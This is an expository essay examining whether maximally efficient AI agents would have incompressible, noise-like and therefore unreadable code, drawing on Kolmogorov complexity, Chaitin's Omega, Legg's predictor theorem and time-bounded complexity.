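# Does optimal compression of a capable agent make its code uninterpretable?

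## The claim that efficient programs look like noise

Compressing data means replacing it with a shorter description from which a machine can rebuild it exactly. Compression works by removing patterns, so a file that no method can shorten further has no patterns left and looks like a record of coin tosses. Since at least 2012, some AI researchers have argued from this that a very capable AI that made the best possible use of its memory and processor would also have no patterns left in its code, and that nobody could read it.

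The conclusion matters to AI safety because some researchers hope to check a powerful system by reading it before anyone has to rely on its behaviour. The mathematics of incompressible strings is well established and about sixty years old. Whether it applies to the code of an intelligent machine is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on words such as "complex" and "unreadable", which have exact meanings in only some of the literature.

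### Programs, complexity and legibility

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a very small example, `for i := 1 to 10000; print 1`, which prints ten thousand ones and stops. A computer stores a program as a string of zeros and ones, so theorems about such strings also apply to programs.

That program is also a description of its output, far shorter than the output itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, however long it takes to run. For ten thousand ones, K(x) is tiny, because the number 10,000 takes about fourteen bits to write and the loop around it adds a fixed number more. The first ten thousand digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate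 them. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, changing the programming language shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, so the measure is dependable for long strings but nearly meaningless for very short ones. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people compress x with a tool such as gzip and use the size of the result as an approximate upper bound.

A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can output it. The best available program is then a print command followed by the string itself. Such strings are the rule, because there are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has a complexity more than ten bits below n. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate the idea with 1001011100, which is more random than 0101010101. The second string is just "01" five times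 over. (At ten digits this is only an illustration, for the reason just given about short strings.)

A program is legible to the extent that a competent reader with limited time can explain how it works and predict what it will do. The loop that prints ones is fully legible. A program that prints digits of π is partly legible, because a mathematician can explain what it is for and why it works but cannot name the ten-thousandth digit without doing the calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives a strict version of the idea, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation in "reasonable" time. What counts as reasonable is subjective. Legibility also depends on whether the reader has to follow the whole program or only the steps that lead to one answer, since a decision tree may be enormous while the path from its root to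 any one answer is short.

Most of today's capable AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts these weights until the network performs well. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, justifies calling the result a program by comparing the weights to a compiled binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activity of the units to the contents of memory. As the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, ordinary software passes from source code to binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

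Recent work shows that a set of weights can literally be a program, and a readable one. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, with no training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the work, and two AI models independently translated Astra's network for the game Breakout back into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the network, two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights are nonzero in a network that learned by trial and error. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports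 similar sparseness in directly written networks for language tasks, where 99% of the parameters are exactly zero and most of the rest are small integers or powers of two. These weights are also highly compressible, however, and by the argument that follows, a really efficient agent's weights would not be.

### The argument step by step

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software minds running on a fixed quantity of matter and asked what people outside it would see. The minds would have many reasons to compress information, such as saving memory, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter suggested that such a society might look more and more like noise as its intelligence grew. Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, applied this idea to a single machine. An artificial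 general intelligence would tend towards more compressed representations of the world because they help it predict, and this compression would make the rationale for its behaviour harder to comprehend.

Both draw on a result that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. A message that uses a channel with optimal efficiency looks like random noise to a receiver who does not know the language. Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended this to radio in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. For a given energy budget, the most efficient radio transmission looks exactly like the glow of a warm body. Any regularity that could reveal the sender would be "the result of less than optimal encoding".

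Put together for an agent, meaning a program that observes and acts in pursuit of some goal, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent has a fixed amount of memory and running time, and more to learn than the memory can hold. Any bit that does no work could be doing some. Removing waste therefore makes the agent more capable, and the most capable agent has no waste left.
2. Waste is redundancy. Suppose the agent's code fills eight million bits and a version of seven million does the same job just as fast. The agent could run the shorter version and put something useful in the spare million, so it was not the best agent for that hardware.
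3. Code without redundancy is incompressible. Chaitin, in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, treats the two as one property: a stream of bits whose complexity equals its size has no redundancy, and the best thing to do with it is to transmit it as it stands.
4. Incompressible strings look random. For infinite sequences this is a theorem: a sequence passes every randomness test that a computer could run exactly when all its initial stretches are nearly incompressible.
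5. To understand something is to compress it, or in Chaitin's words "comprehension is compression". A theory as long as the data it covers explains nothing. Since no shorter description of the agent's code exists, no explanation of it exists, and the code is unreadable.

The argument is appealing largely because none of its premises concern neural networks, training or human psychology. If it holds, it applies to any agent that reaches the limit of its hardware, including one that careful engineers wrote by hand.

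The last link also has a formal version. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. If g has lower Kolmogorov complexity than f, the two must disagree on some input, because identical functions have the same complexity. Rao counts a function as interpretable when its complexity is below a threshold k, which represents the reader's cognitive capacity. An AI whose complexity is above k therefore has no exact explanation that the reader can understand.

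### Wyeth's essay

The main modern statement of this claim is *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025). Wyeth proposes that intelligent algorithms become very complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible, even when they start from a simple kernel. He is arguing against the hope that someone could write a beautiful algorithm for intelligence and make it safe by making it clear. Wyeth associates this kind of clean, carefully commented code with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk.

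Wyeth supports this claim with four points. First, fairly simple training algorithms in deep learning have produced very complex networks. Wyeth links this to the "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods which scale with computation eventually outperform human-centric ones. The essay *The Bitter Lesson* also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Second, Shane Legg's theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex. Third, insofar as understanding is compression, Wyeth pictures maximal compression of deep knowledge as packing a brain with white noise, or with what looks like white noise from outside, and adds that "to the right machine, it is executable noise". Fourth, by Blum's speedup theorem, some problems have no fastest program,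 because every program for them can be replaced by a faster one.

Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification" and concedes that its more rigorous supporting arguments tend to apply more narrowly, so the case is not conclusive. Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Starting out short might then make it no safer.

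Only one of these supports is about whether efficient programs look like noise. Deep learning's record and Legg's theorem concern how complicated a capable program has to be, and Blum's theorem concerns whether a best program exists, so none of the three is a reason to expect incompressible code.

### Four claims inside the argument

Four separate claims pass for one another here, and they answer to different evidence.

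One claim is about the shortest program for a given behaviour. *The Halting Probability Omega* calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. The definition ignores running time, so an elegant program might take longer than the age of the universe to finish. An elegant program also need not be hard to read. A loop that prints ten thousand ones is close to the shortest program for its job, and a beginner can read it. Proof is the natural evidence for claims of this kind, because K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, is uncomputable, and testing cannot in general certify that a program is the shortest.

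The problem is different on real hardware, where an agent needs the best program that fits within limits on memory and time. A table of precomputed answers makes a program longer but faster, and the faster program may well be the better agent. That is why the eight-million-bit example needed the words "just as fast". The example also needed an agent with more to learn than it could store, and a small task does not give an agent that much to learn. Astra's Breakout network leaves 96% of its weights at zero and still scored 514, 550 and 307 in the three runs by Goworek and colleagues. On handwritten digits, which no tidy rule describes, Astra's networks got about 50% right, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Theory about time-bounded complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an output within a stated number of steps) is relevant to the claim that efficient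 programs look like noise, as are cases where optimisation has gone a long way under a real limit, such as machine code found by exhaustive search, evolved circuits and trained networks.

A separate claim, that a capable program must be complex, concerns the total information in the program, whereas compressibility is a ratio. A record of a thousand coin tosses is incompressible but contains only about a thousand bits, while a large encyclopaedia shrinks a good deal under gzip and still contains far more. *Complexity and Intelligence* warns against a similar confusion between the everyday sense of "complexity", a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears, and the strict mathematical one. The best reason to expect a high total is how much a capable program must know about the world, which has little to do with efficiency. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* asked whether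 facts like "tires are usually black" would be in the source code of an elegant AI. If they are, the code is extremely complicated because the world is. If not, the code must be a learning algorithm that will find these facts and store them somewhere. The way to test the claim is to count bits, for example by measuring how far a network's weights can shrink before its performance suffers.

The claim that a limited reader cannot explain the program is the one that matters for safety, and it is the furthest from what the mathematics proves. When Chaitin equates comprehension with compression, he means that a short program is an understanding of the data it produces. The noise argument instead treats the program itself as data that needs a theory. But people rarely explain a program by writing a shorter one. A textbook may spend five pages on a ten-line sorting routine, and those pages take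 up no memory in the machine that runs it. Rao's theorem does not rule out such longer explanations, since it concerns only explanations simpler than the system they describe.

A program's complexity doesn't determine how legible it is. A program that looks up its answers in a table of a million random numbers is complex and nearly incompressible, yet anyone can explain it in a sentence and predict its answer to any query by finding the right row. Conversely, Finzi and colleagues point to pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret key into a long output. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program and a small key produce it, but cryptographers conjecture that no efficient observer without the key can tell it from coin tosses. How random something looks therefore depends on the observer's resources and prior knowledge. The efficient radio message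 looks like noise to a listener who doesn't know the format, but someone reading an AI's code normally has the equivalent of the format in the processor's manual or the description of the network's architecture.

Evidence about legibility therefore has to come from readers. A common test is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone with an explanation can predict a model's outputs. The reader may be given a new input, or an altered version of an input whose result they have already seen. Language models now often replace the human reader, but they can predict the outputs without using the explanation, so a good score from a language model is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person. For ordinary source code, *Back to the Future* (2026) scores readability against 1,100 samples that people had rated. Unexpected names and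 unrelated logic in the middle of a computation can both confuse a reader. Neither has much to do with Kolmogorov complexity, and a good variable name makes the source code longer.

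## What is proved about the shortest programs

The noise argument rests partly on a theorem that the shortest program for any output is itself nearly incompressible, and so looks random in an exact sense. Shane Legg's theorem about predictors similarly supports the claim that some capable programs must be complex. However, none of these proofs involves readers, and the argument is weak where it moves from "incompressible" to "unreadable".

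### Why nobody can compress a shortest program

There are 2^n strings of n bits. Shortening one by more than ten bits requires a program of fewer than n − 10 bits that outputs it. Only 2^(n−10) − 1 such programs exist, counting every length from zero up, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. As Grünwald and Vitányi point out, the same count applies to every coding scheme that lets a receiver recover the original. Any such scheme that shortens some files must lengthen others.

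This count is about strings in general, so shortest programs need a separate proof. Let p be a shortest program for some output x, and write |p| for its length in bits. Suppose another program, q, outputs the text of p. A small wrapper can run q and then run the result as a program, so the wrapper and q together output x. If the wrapper takes c bits, the pair takes |q| + c bits, which cannot be less than |p| because p is a shortest program for x. So |q| is at least |p| − c for every such q, and therefore K(p) ≥ |p| − c. The same wrapper works for every p, so c stays fixed however long p is. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives the general version.

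If c is 100 bits, for example, nobody can compress a shortest program of 10,000 bits below 9,900. That value of c is realistic. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, a programming course, Chaitin built a working universal machine in a version of LISP that uses seven bits per character. On that machine, running two programs and pairing their outputs takes only 56 bits of extra code, and a 20-character routine that reads a simple coded string takes 140 bits.

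The bound also holds, slightly weakened, for programs that are only close to the shortest. If p is 500 bits longer than it needs to be, the same reasoning shows that it can lose at most 600. Nor does it matter that an agent takes inputs while p here simply prints x, since the wrapper can unpack the agent's code first and then run it on whatever arrives. (Unpacking takes time, which K leaves out and a real machine cannot.)

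"Looks random" has an exact meaning here too. Per Martin-Löf defined a statistical test as a way to pick out suspicious strings at increasingly strict levels. At level m, the test may reject at most one in 2^m strings of any given length, and a program must be able to list the rejected strings. Martin-Löf proved that incompressible strings pass every such test, up to a constant that depends on the test. A long shortest program therefore cannot be a palindrome, because half of it would be enough to describe the whole. It also cannot begin with zeros for half its length or have zeros as only a third of its bits. It should not even have exactly as many zeros as ones, because an exact balance is itself a pattern, which can shorten the description of a 10,000-bit string by about seven bits. Bédard (2025) sets this last case as an exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

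The converse fails, since the most random strings are not programs. On a machine whose programs mark their own end, printing a random string takes enough bits to specify both the string and its length, so the complexity of a very random string is slightly more than its length. *Limits of the Kucera-Gacs coding method* (2017) states that the machine never produces an output from such a string. If a program runs and halts, a fixed routine can read it and print its text, so its complexity exceeds its length by at most a constant. A working program is therefore slightly less random than the most random strings of the same length. But the difference grows only with the logarithm of the length, and at 10,000 bits it is roughly twenty bits, which would not help someone reading the code.

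### Chaitin's limit and the number Omega

Every output has a shortest program, but proving that a given program is a shortest one is usually impossible. Chaitin, who calls such programs elegant, shows this in *The Halting Probability Omega* by describing a program P. P searches through all the proofs in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, for a proof that some program larger than P is elegant. If it finds one, it runs that program and outputs the result. P would then be a smaller program with the same output, so the larger program would not be elegant. Therefore, if the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that any program larger than P is elegant.

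P consists mostly of the code that generates the system's theorems. If the smallest program that generates them has N bits, the system cannot prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant. So a formal system can prove only finitely many programs elegant, though there are infinitely many elegant programs. Bédard illustrates a closely related result by supposing that standard set theory has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000, but set theory could not prove this for any of them.

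*Notes on random reals* (2012) proves that no algorithm can list infinitely many shortest programs and nothing else, so generating shortest programs instead of checking them does not get around this problem. If such an algorithm existed, a short search routine could use it to find the first listed program with more than a million bits and run it. The routine needs only its own code and the number one million, so it would be a far shorter program with the same output, contradicting the claim that the listed program was the shortest.

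For the noise argument, this means the theorem K(p) ≥ |p| − c describes an ideal that engineers could not confirm they had reached. The eight-million-bit agent of the earlier example could be the shortest of its kind, but nobody could prove it from axioms of ordinary size. The most anyone could do is disprove it by finding a shorter version. Searching through all possible proofs is also impractical. Chaitin (1997), in *The Limits of Mathematics*, the final version of the same course, says that going through them in order of size would never get as far as proofs one page long.

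Chaitin's most famous example of an incompressible object is a number he calls Omega. The idea starts with a list that records whether each program eventually halts. Such a list would be extremely valuable, because Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program. But the list would use far more bits than necessary. For a thousand programs, it is enough to know how many halt, which takes about ten bits. Someone could run all thousand side by side until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never would.

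Omega is the extreme case of this saving. It is the probability that a computer will halt if coin tosses supply the bits of its program, so each halting program of k bits adds 2^(−k) to it. The first N binary digits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. To find out, one can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have halted. Once the total matches Omega in its first N digits, no other program of N bits or fewer can halt, because its contribution would push the total above Omega. Bédard notes that a few thousand digits would settle whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes, since a short program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one.

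These digits are incompressible. A fixed routine can use the first N digits to work out the output of every program of up to N bits, then print the first string that none of those programs produces. That string has a complexity above N, so no program much shorter than N bits can produce the first N digits.

Omega is therefore about as good an example as the noise argument could have. Every digit carries information, and the digits look like coin tosses. Yet Omega has a one-line definition, and a reader can say exactly what its digits encode without being able to compute them. Omega is also useless in practice, because the time needed to extract from it which programs halt grows faster than any computable function.

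### What a powerful predictor must contain

Legg's theorem is about a different claim, that a capable program must have high total complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a predictor is a program that sees the first bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, and requires it to learn only sequences that some program can generate.

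Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. For any predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier bits, so all its predictions are wrong. This is a diagonal argument, of the kind Turing used for the halting problem. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor and a fixed piece of code that flips its predictions, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor.

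The main theorem is that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. The predictor cannot learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n, and the predictor's complexity is at most a constant below the sequence's. If that constant is 100 bits, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity of at least about 9,900 bits.

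Legg then uses an argument like Chaitin's. Suppose a program searches a formal system for a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and prints the first predictor for which it finds one. The program is short, because apart from its fixed code it needs only the number n. But any predictor it printed would have a complexity of about n or more. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems. This is a form of Gödel incompleteness, because predictors this powerful exist but the formal system cannot be used to prove that any particular one is that powerful. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

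Both results sound discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a powerful learner. But Legg also shows how to build a predictor that almost matches the lower bound, and it is quite easy to follow. It needs one stored number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output for ever. After seeing k bits, the predictor does this:

1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel.
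2. Stop when h of them have each produced k + 1 bits.
3. Among their outputs, look for any whose first k bits match the bits seen so far.
4. Predict the next bit of the match. If there are two, use the one whose program comes first in dictionary order, and if there are none, predict a fixed bit.

The predictor uses the number h because some programs will stall, and without h it could not determine when to stop waiting for their output. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that run forever can produce that much output. Any sequence of complexity up to n comes from one of these programs, and the predictor eventually settles on the right one.

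The steps above are the same for every n, so the loop has a fixed length. The stored number takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10,028 bits for n = 10,000. If the loop takes 1,000 bits, the stored number makes up about nine-tenths of the program for n = 10,000 and 99.9% for n = 1,000,000. The stored number must also be nearly incompressible, since otherwise the whole predictor would be smaller than Legg's theorem allows. The program is therefore of near-minimal size and made up almost entirely of random-looking bits, yet a paragraph is enough to explain it, because the necessary complexity is in the data and the structure is legible.

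The incompleteness result does not undermine this explanation. Legg proves that the predictor works if h is the correct count, but for large n, nobody can prove that a particular stored number is the correct count. A reader can therefore know exactly how the program works without being able to check that it stores the right number.

Legg's predictor shows that high complexity alone does not make a mechanism unreadable. The predictor is legible because a person can say in one sentence what h means. But complex data can still make a program hard to understand. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, is also fixed, readable code that acts on stored bits, yet knowing that it runs whatever is in a file explains nothing about the file. The theorem does not establish whether a person could explain the stored contents of a capable agent as simply as h.

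The theorem is also limited because only strange sequences require complex predictors. A predictor that always guesses 0 eventually learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of zeros, however complex its beginning. Legg also shows that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, for all large n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. It does so by running all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. The sequences it fails to learn are, as Legg says, practically impossible to compute.

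That simple predictor would need about 10^60 steps after seeing only 100 bits, so it is not a realistic model of an agent. Legg adds that the lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include time or memory, because flipping a bit takes so little of either. If the predictor is limited as well as the sequences, it must again be complex, so the theorem is more relevant to real machines than its assumption of unlimited resources suggests.

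### Typical programs and selected ones

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, comes closer to addressing whether an explanation exists. Seiller treats an algorithm as a diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation such as "take the remainder", and a program as the result of filling in every operation with machine instructions. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers uses remainders, and programmers can fill in the remainder step in different ways, such as by repeated subtraction.

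A neural network is already a sequence of operations on matrices, so its full list of weights could count as an algorithm in this sense. Seiller thinks it should not, because people should be able to understand and communicate an algorithm. He therefore asks for a succinct algorithm, one whose size as a fraction of the program's size approaches zero as programs grow. If the limit were the square root of the program's size, a million-bit program would need an algorithm of at most a thousand bits. Seiller regards having such an algorithm as a strong form of explainability.

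Seiller's Proposition 2 is that the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as program size increases. This is the counting argument again. There are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of up to a thousand bits and 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so the short descriptions can cover almost none of the strings. Seiller infers that we should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of large neural networks to have succinct algorithms.

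The proof depends on a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm into one program. Without it, a diagram with a single step labelled "do the whole job" would be a succinct algorithm for any task. The requirement is reasonable for counting, but it is stricter than what people usually expect of an explanation. For example, someone can explain Euclid's method without saying which register holds which number.

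Rao has a similar result about random functions, which give a yes or no for each of 2^n inputs, with a coin toss deciding every answer. Rao's method of proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is enough to establish the main point, that random functions have no good short explanations. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because an explanation that copies 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

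But nobody deploys a random function or a random program. Almost all strings of a million bits do nothing useful, so the programs that can play chess or translate French are a vanishing fraction of them. Programs with succinct algorithms are another vanishing fraction, and counting cannot show whether the two sets are almost identical or barely overlap. For example, sorted lists are extremely rare among all lists, yet a sorting routine produces nothing else.

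It therefore matters how the program was selected. If it was selected for being the shortest, Seiller's proposition isn't needed, because the bound K(p) ≥ |p| − c already excludes a much shorter algorithm under any fixed procedure. Selection for performance is different, because training starts from random weights and moves away from them, and a person or an AI model that writes weights directly never starts there. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote, with nearly all their weights at zero, are about as far from generic as a network can be. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they are also exceptional.

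### From "incompressible" to "unreadable"

Suppose a program is the shortest for its job, and so has no much shorter description. The last step of the noise argument is that it therefore has no explanation. One problem is that K measures descriptions for a machine that starts with no information, while readers already know a great deal. K(p | y) accounts for prior knowledge y. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs p when given y, and it can be far below K(p). Bédard proves an extreme case, in which a fixed routine is given an output x and the length of its shortest program. The routine can recover such a program by running all programs of that length until one outputs x. The incompressible program therefore contains almost no further information for someone who has x and that length.

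This has limited practical use, because the search would take far too long and, for an agent, x would have to include the agent's behaviour in every possible situation. But it shows that whether a string is incompressible depends on what the observer already has. A mathematician who reads a proof, or a programmer who recognises a standard method in unfamiliar code, relies on knowledge that K(p) leaves out.

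Another problem is that some incompressible programs are easy to explain. Euclid's method takes only a few lines: while y is not zero, replace x by y and y by the remainder of x divided by y. Even if it were reduced to the fewest possible characters, a schoolteacher could explain it in one lesson. This example is rather weak evidence, because the bound K(p) ≥ |p| − 100 is trivial for a program of under 100 bits. Legg's predictor is better evidence, because it can be made arbitrarily long without needing a longer explanation, and nearly all of it is incompressible.

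Rao proves that an explanation simpler than the system it explains must be wrong somewhere, and that a perfect explanation has exactly the same complexity as the system. The shortest program is therefore its own simplest perfect explanation, and it counts as interpretable whenever its complexity is below the reader's limit k. Redundancy does not change this, so a program with a complexity of seven million bits is equally far beyond the limit whether its code fills seven million bits or eight million. If there is a barrier, it comes from the amount of information in the program, and making the code less compact would not remove it.

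Structure in the formal sense also differs from the structure a reader looks for. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a method, due to Kolmogorov, that divides a string's description into a structural part and a random part. For an incompressible string, the structural part is nearly empty, because the best model is roughly "some string of this length". Applied to the text of Legg's predictor for a large n, the method would find almost no structure, because the loop, which is the part a person would read, is so short that its length falls within the constants the theory ignores.

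Communication theory has dealt with this difference from the beginning. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Someone who wants to send a long series of results could use three bits for each race. Sending 0 for the first horse, 10 for the second, 110 for the third, 1110 for the fourth and six-bit codes for the others takes two bits per race on average, the fewest any code can achieve. The stream of bits is then statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses, so an eavesdropper would find no pattern in it. But anyone with the table of codes can read it. For example, 0101110 means that the first horse won, then the second, then the fourth.

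The efficient radio signals that Lachmann and colleagues describe also depend on a codebook. In their thought experiment, the sender and receiver agree in advance which state of the radiation inside a mirrored tube stands for which message, so the receiver can recover every bit. In both cases, the message looks like noise only to someone without the codebook, and efficient encoding doesn't prevent a reader from having it.

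How far this helps with an AI depends on who has its codebook. The processor's manual covers the instructions but not what a stored number stands for, and if a system has developed its own way of representing the world, nobody may have written that down. But because the hardware can run only its own instructions, an agent that stores its knowledge in a private code must also contain the routine that decodes it, and anyone who has the whole program has that routine. The reader must then understand the decoder, which may be as simple as the table of horses or as obscure as the knowledge it unpacks.

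## The best program for a fixed memory and running time

On a real machine, the best program is the one that performs best within the available memory and time. It may be far longer than the shortest program with the same behaviour. It can also be described very briefly, as the winner of an exhaustive search. The best program therefore need not be incompressible, although no physical computer could reconstruct it from that description.

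### A short description of the winner

Fix a task, a size limit of n bits and a time limit of T steps. Let U be a program that runs any given program on the task for at most T steps and returns a score. Let p* be the highest-scoring program of at most n bits. If several programs tie, p* is the shortest of them, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short.

The following procedure finds p*:

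1. Go through all programs of up to n bits in dictionary order.
2. Run U on each of them.
3. Keep a record of the best score so far and the first program that reached it.
4. At the end of the list, print that program.

This procedure is a program that outputs p*. It consists of a fixed loop of c bits and a description of U, n and T. So K(p*) ≤ K(U, n, T) + c, where K(U, n, T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs all three. This bound hardly grows with n, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits.

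Suppose that n is one billion, T is one trillion and the task is chess. U goes through every legal position and counts those in which the candidate picks a perfect move. Writing down n and T takes about 70 bits. The rules of chess and the scoring routine might take five thousand bits in a compact language, and the search loop might take a few hundred. If extra memory keeps improving the play, p* uses nearly all of its billion bits, but its complexity is less than a hundred-thousandth of its length.

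Unpacking it is much harder, because the list contains about 2^1,000,000,001 programs. That number has about 301 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

No other program does better than p* on the same hardware, so p* has no waste in the sense that matters to an engineer. By Kolmogorov's measure, though, it is almost entirely redundant, because the search procedure, with an added instruction to run the program it finds, would play exactly the same moves from a few thousand bits. The noise argument depends on the assumption that an agent without waste has no redundancy and so is incompressible, and p* is a counterexample. The proof that shortest programs are incompressible still holds, since p* is not the shortest program for its behaviour. The eight-million-bit agent in the earlier example could be made a million bits shorter only because the shorter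 version was just as fast, and p* may have no such version.

A weaker form of the noise argument still holds. Suppose a small routine could rebuild p* from a file a tenth shorter, in a thousandth of the time allowed. A rival program could store the shorter file, rebuild p* at the start of each run and use the spare hundred million bits for something else. If those bits raised its score by more than the lost time lowered it, the rival would beat p*, which is impossible because p* is by definition the best program. So p* should contain little redundancy that a small, fast routine could restore on the same hardware. Even this weaker argument depends on whether storage or working memory is scarce. The rebuilt copy takes up working memory while it runs, so compression saves only storage unless the machine can unpack the program a piece at a time.

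### Bits that no search supplies

The bound is low only when the task has a short description. Chess has short rules, but for a task such as predicting the next word in a library of books, U has to contain the library or some description of it. If that takes more than n bits, the bound allows p* to be incompressible. In the extreme case, where the task is to recite a billion recorded coin tosses, p* has to consist almost entirely of the record. Facts such as the usual colour of tyres also have to come from the task and its world, since searching cannot derive them from n and T.

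Ties between equally good programs can add randomness too. If p* left a thousand bits unused, there would be 2^1000 equally good versions of it, and choosing among them at random would give a program with a thousand random bits that do nothing. Breaking ties by dictionary order prevents this. The more tightly a task determines its best program, the fewer such arbitrary bits there can be.

Like the search, training a neural network unpacks a short description, and in this case somebody has actually done the unpacking. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, with no human games. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a short program and a random seed determine, in principle, everything about AlphaZero. Finzi and colleagues note that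 its weights hold megabytes of information and took thousands of hours to compute on specialised chips. Kolmogorov complexity counts almost none of that information, because it ignores the computation needed to produce it.

The bound on K(p*) takes a few lines to derive, and similar results have been published. The most general is the rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which Finzi and colleagues quote. Under this rule, applying a procedure f to an object x adds at most the complexity of f, plus a constant. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) applies the same idea to any system that changes step by step under a computable rule. The complexity of the system's state at time t is at most that of the rule, the starting state and the number t together, plus a constant. An exhaustive search is a system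 of this kind.

The most similar construction is in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), which uses it to make sense of a remark by Kolmogorov. For a length n and a time limit t(n), the construction takes the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits can output within t(n) steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are n-bit strings. An exhaustive search finds it, so its complexity is only of the order of log n. For a billion-bit string, that means about thirty bits to specify n, plus a constant. With unlimited time, the string is therefore nearly as simple as a string of zeros, even though no short program can produce it within the time limit.

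### Random on the surface

That string has low Kolmogorov complexity and high time-bounded complexity. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in at most t steps. It never increases as t grows, and it eventually reaches the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), so each string has a curve of program length against running time. For the chess program, the curve is down to a few thousand bits once t is large enough to complete the search. When t allows only enough time to print the string, K^t(x) could be close to a billion bits. The shape of the curve between these points is unknown, and depends on whether there is a faster way to find good chess programs than trying them all.

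Semenov and colleagues recount a 1979 example by Leonard Adleman. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute, while a random number of the same size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1" is also a short description of a number, but finding that number requires factorising, which was a lot of work in 1979. An ordinary laptop now does it in about a second, so the example would need a larger number today.

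Kolmogorov had planned to study these curves in 1965 but never published the work. Semenov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that the curve changes with the model of computer, and no model is obviously right. The other is that basic questions about the curve quickly lead to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

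The physicist Charles Bennett, who is not the Bennett of the noise argument, defined an object's logical depth as the time it takes to produce the object from a nearly shortest description of it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A random string is also shallow because a program only has to copy it out. In a passage that Chaitin printed in 1977, a deep structure is "superficially random but subtly redundant", and its depth reflects the work needed to expose the redundancy. Bennett argued that organised information, such as the sequence of bases in DNA, is most probably the product of a very long process.

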